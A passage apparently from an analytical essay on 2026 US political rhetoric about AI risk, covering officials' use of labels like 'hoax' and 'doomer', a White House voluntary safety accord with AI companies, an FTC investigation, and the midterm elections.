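| Mid-September | Sacks, as co-chair of the president's science council | "panic", "psyop", "regulatory capture" | OpenAI, Anthropic and politicians seeking votes |

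The Defense Department's slogan, posted on X in a graphic that looked AI-generated, is the clearest official use of either label that year. The department used "Americanism" against the AI industry's critics, echoing a word that Hawley had used against the industry itself. He had told the conference a year earlier that Americanism could not coexist with transhumanism.

The evidence for "doomer" is thinner. PJ Media reported in September that Sacks had portrayed alarm about AI as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, but he had coined that phrase in 2025. A headline carried by Sugata AI's *AI and the end of humanity?* attributes "OK, doomer" to an unnamed Trump official. If the headline is accurate, the official was presumably using the word in its ordinary sense, for someone warning of extinction.

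"Hoax" had some advantages over "doomer" for a president. People could understand it without having heard of Open Philanthropy, and Trump's supporters already associated the word with his other enemies. But it also committed him to a stronger claim, because calling the risk a hoax implies that there is none. Sacks could call people doomers and still say, as he often did, that the risk was above zero.

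### The September accord and the midterms

On 29 September, eight days after repeating that the danger was a hoax, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House, and they signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to police themselves and to coordinate. Amodei took part, and Greg Brockman stood in for Altman. Sacks appeared in the official picture.

In a conversation published by Shapira, the writer Robert Wright said he thought Trump was trying to avoid "getting run over by the doom train". He expected little to come of the accord, or of a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that became public the same week. He thought the investigation would let Republican candidates tell voters before November that they were dealing with AI. Wright and Shapira both worry about the technology, so they may have been quick to see their own influence.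 But a safety accord would be an odd response to a risk considered a hoax. The accord is also consistent with Sacks's view that companies should manage the risk without a law.

The midterms did not really test the labels, because Leading the Future advertised mostly on subjects other than AI and Democrats won both chambers for reasons that went far beyond AI. Both sides continued to argue about secret money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action, which favours regulation, for using a non-profit to obscure its donors, while Leading the Future named all of its donors. The criticism carries some weight because Transformer depends on a funder of AI safety work.
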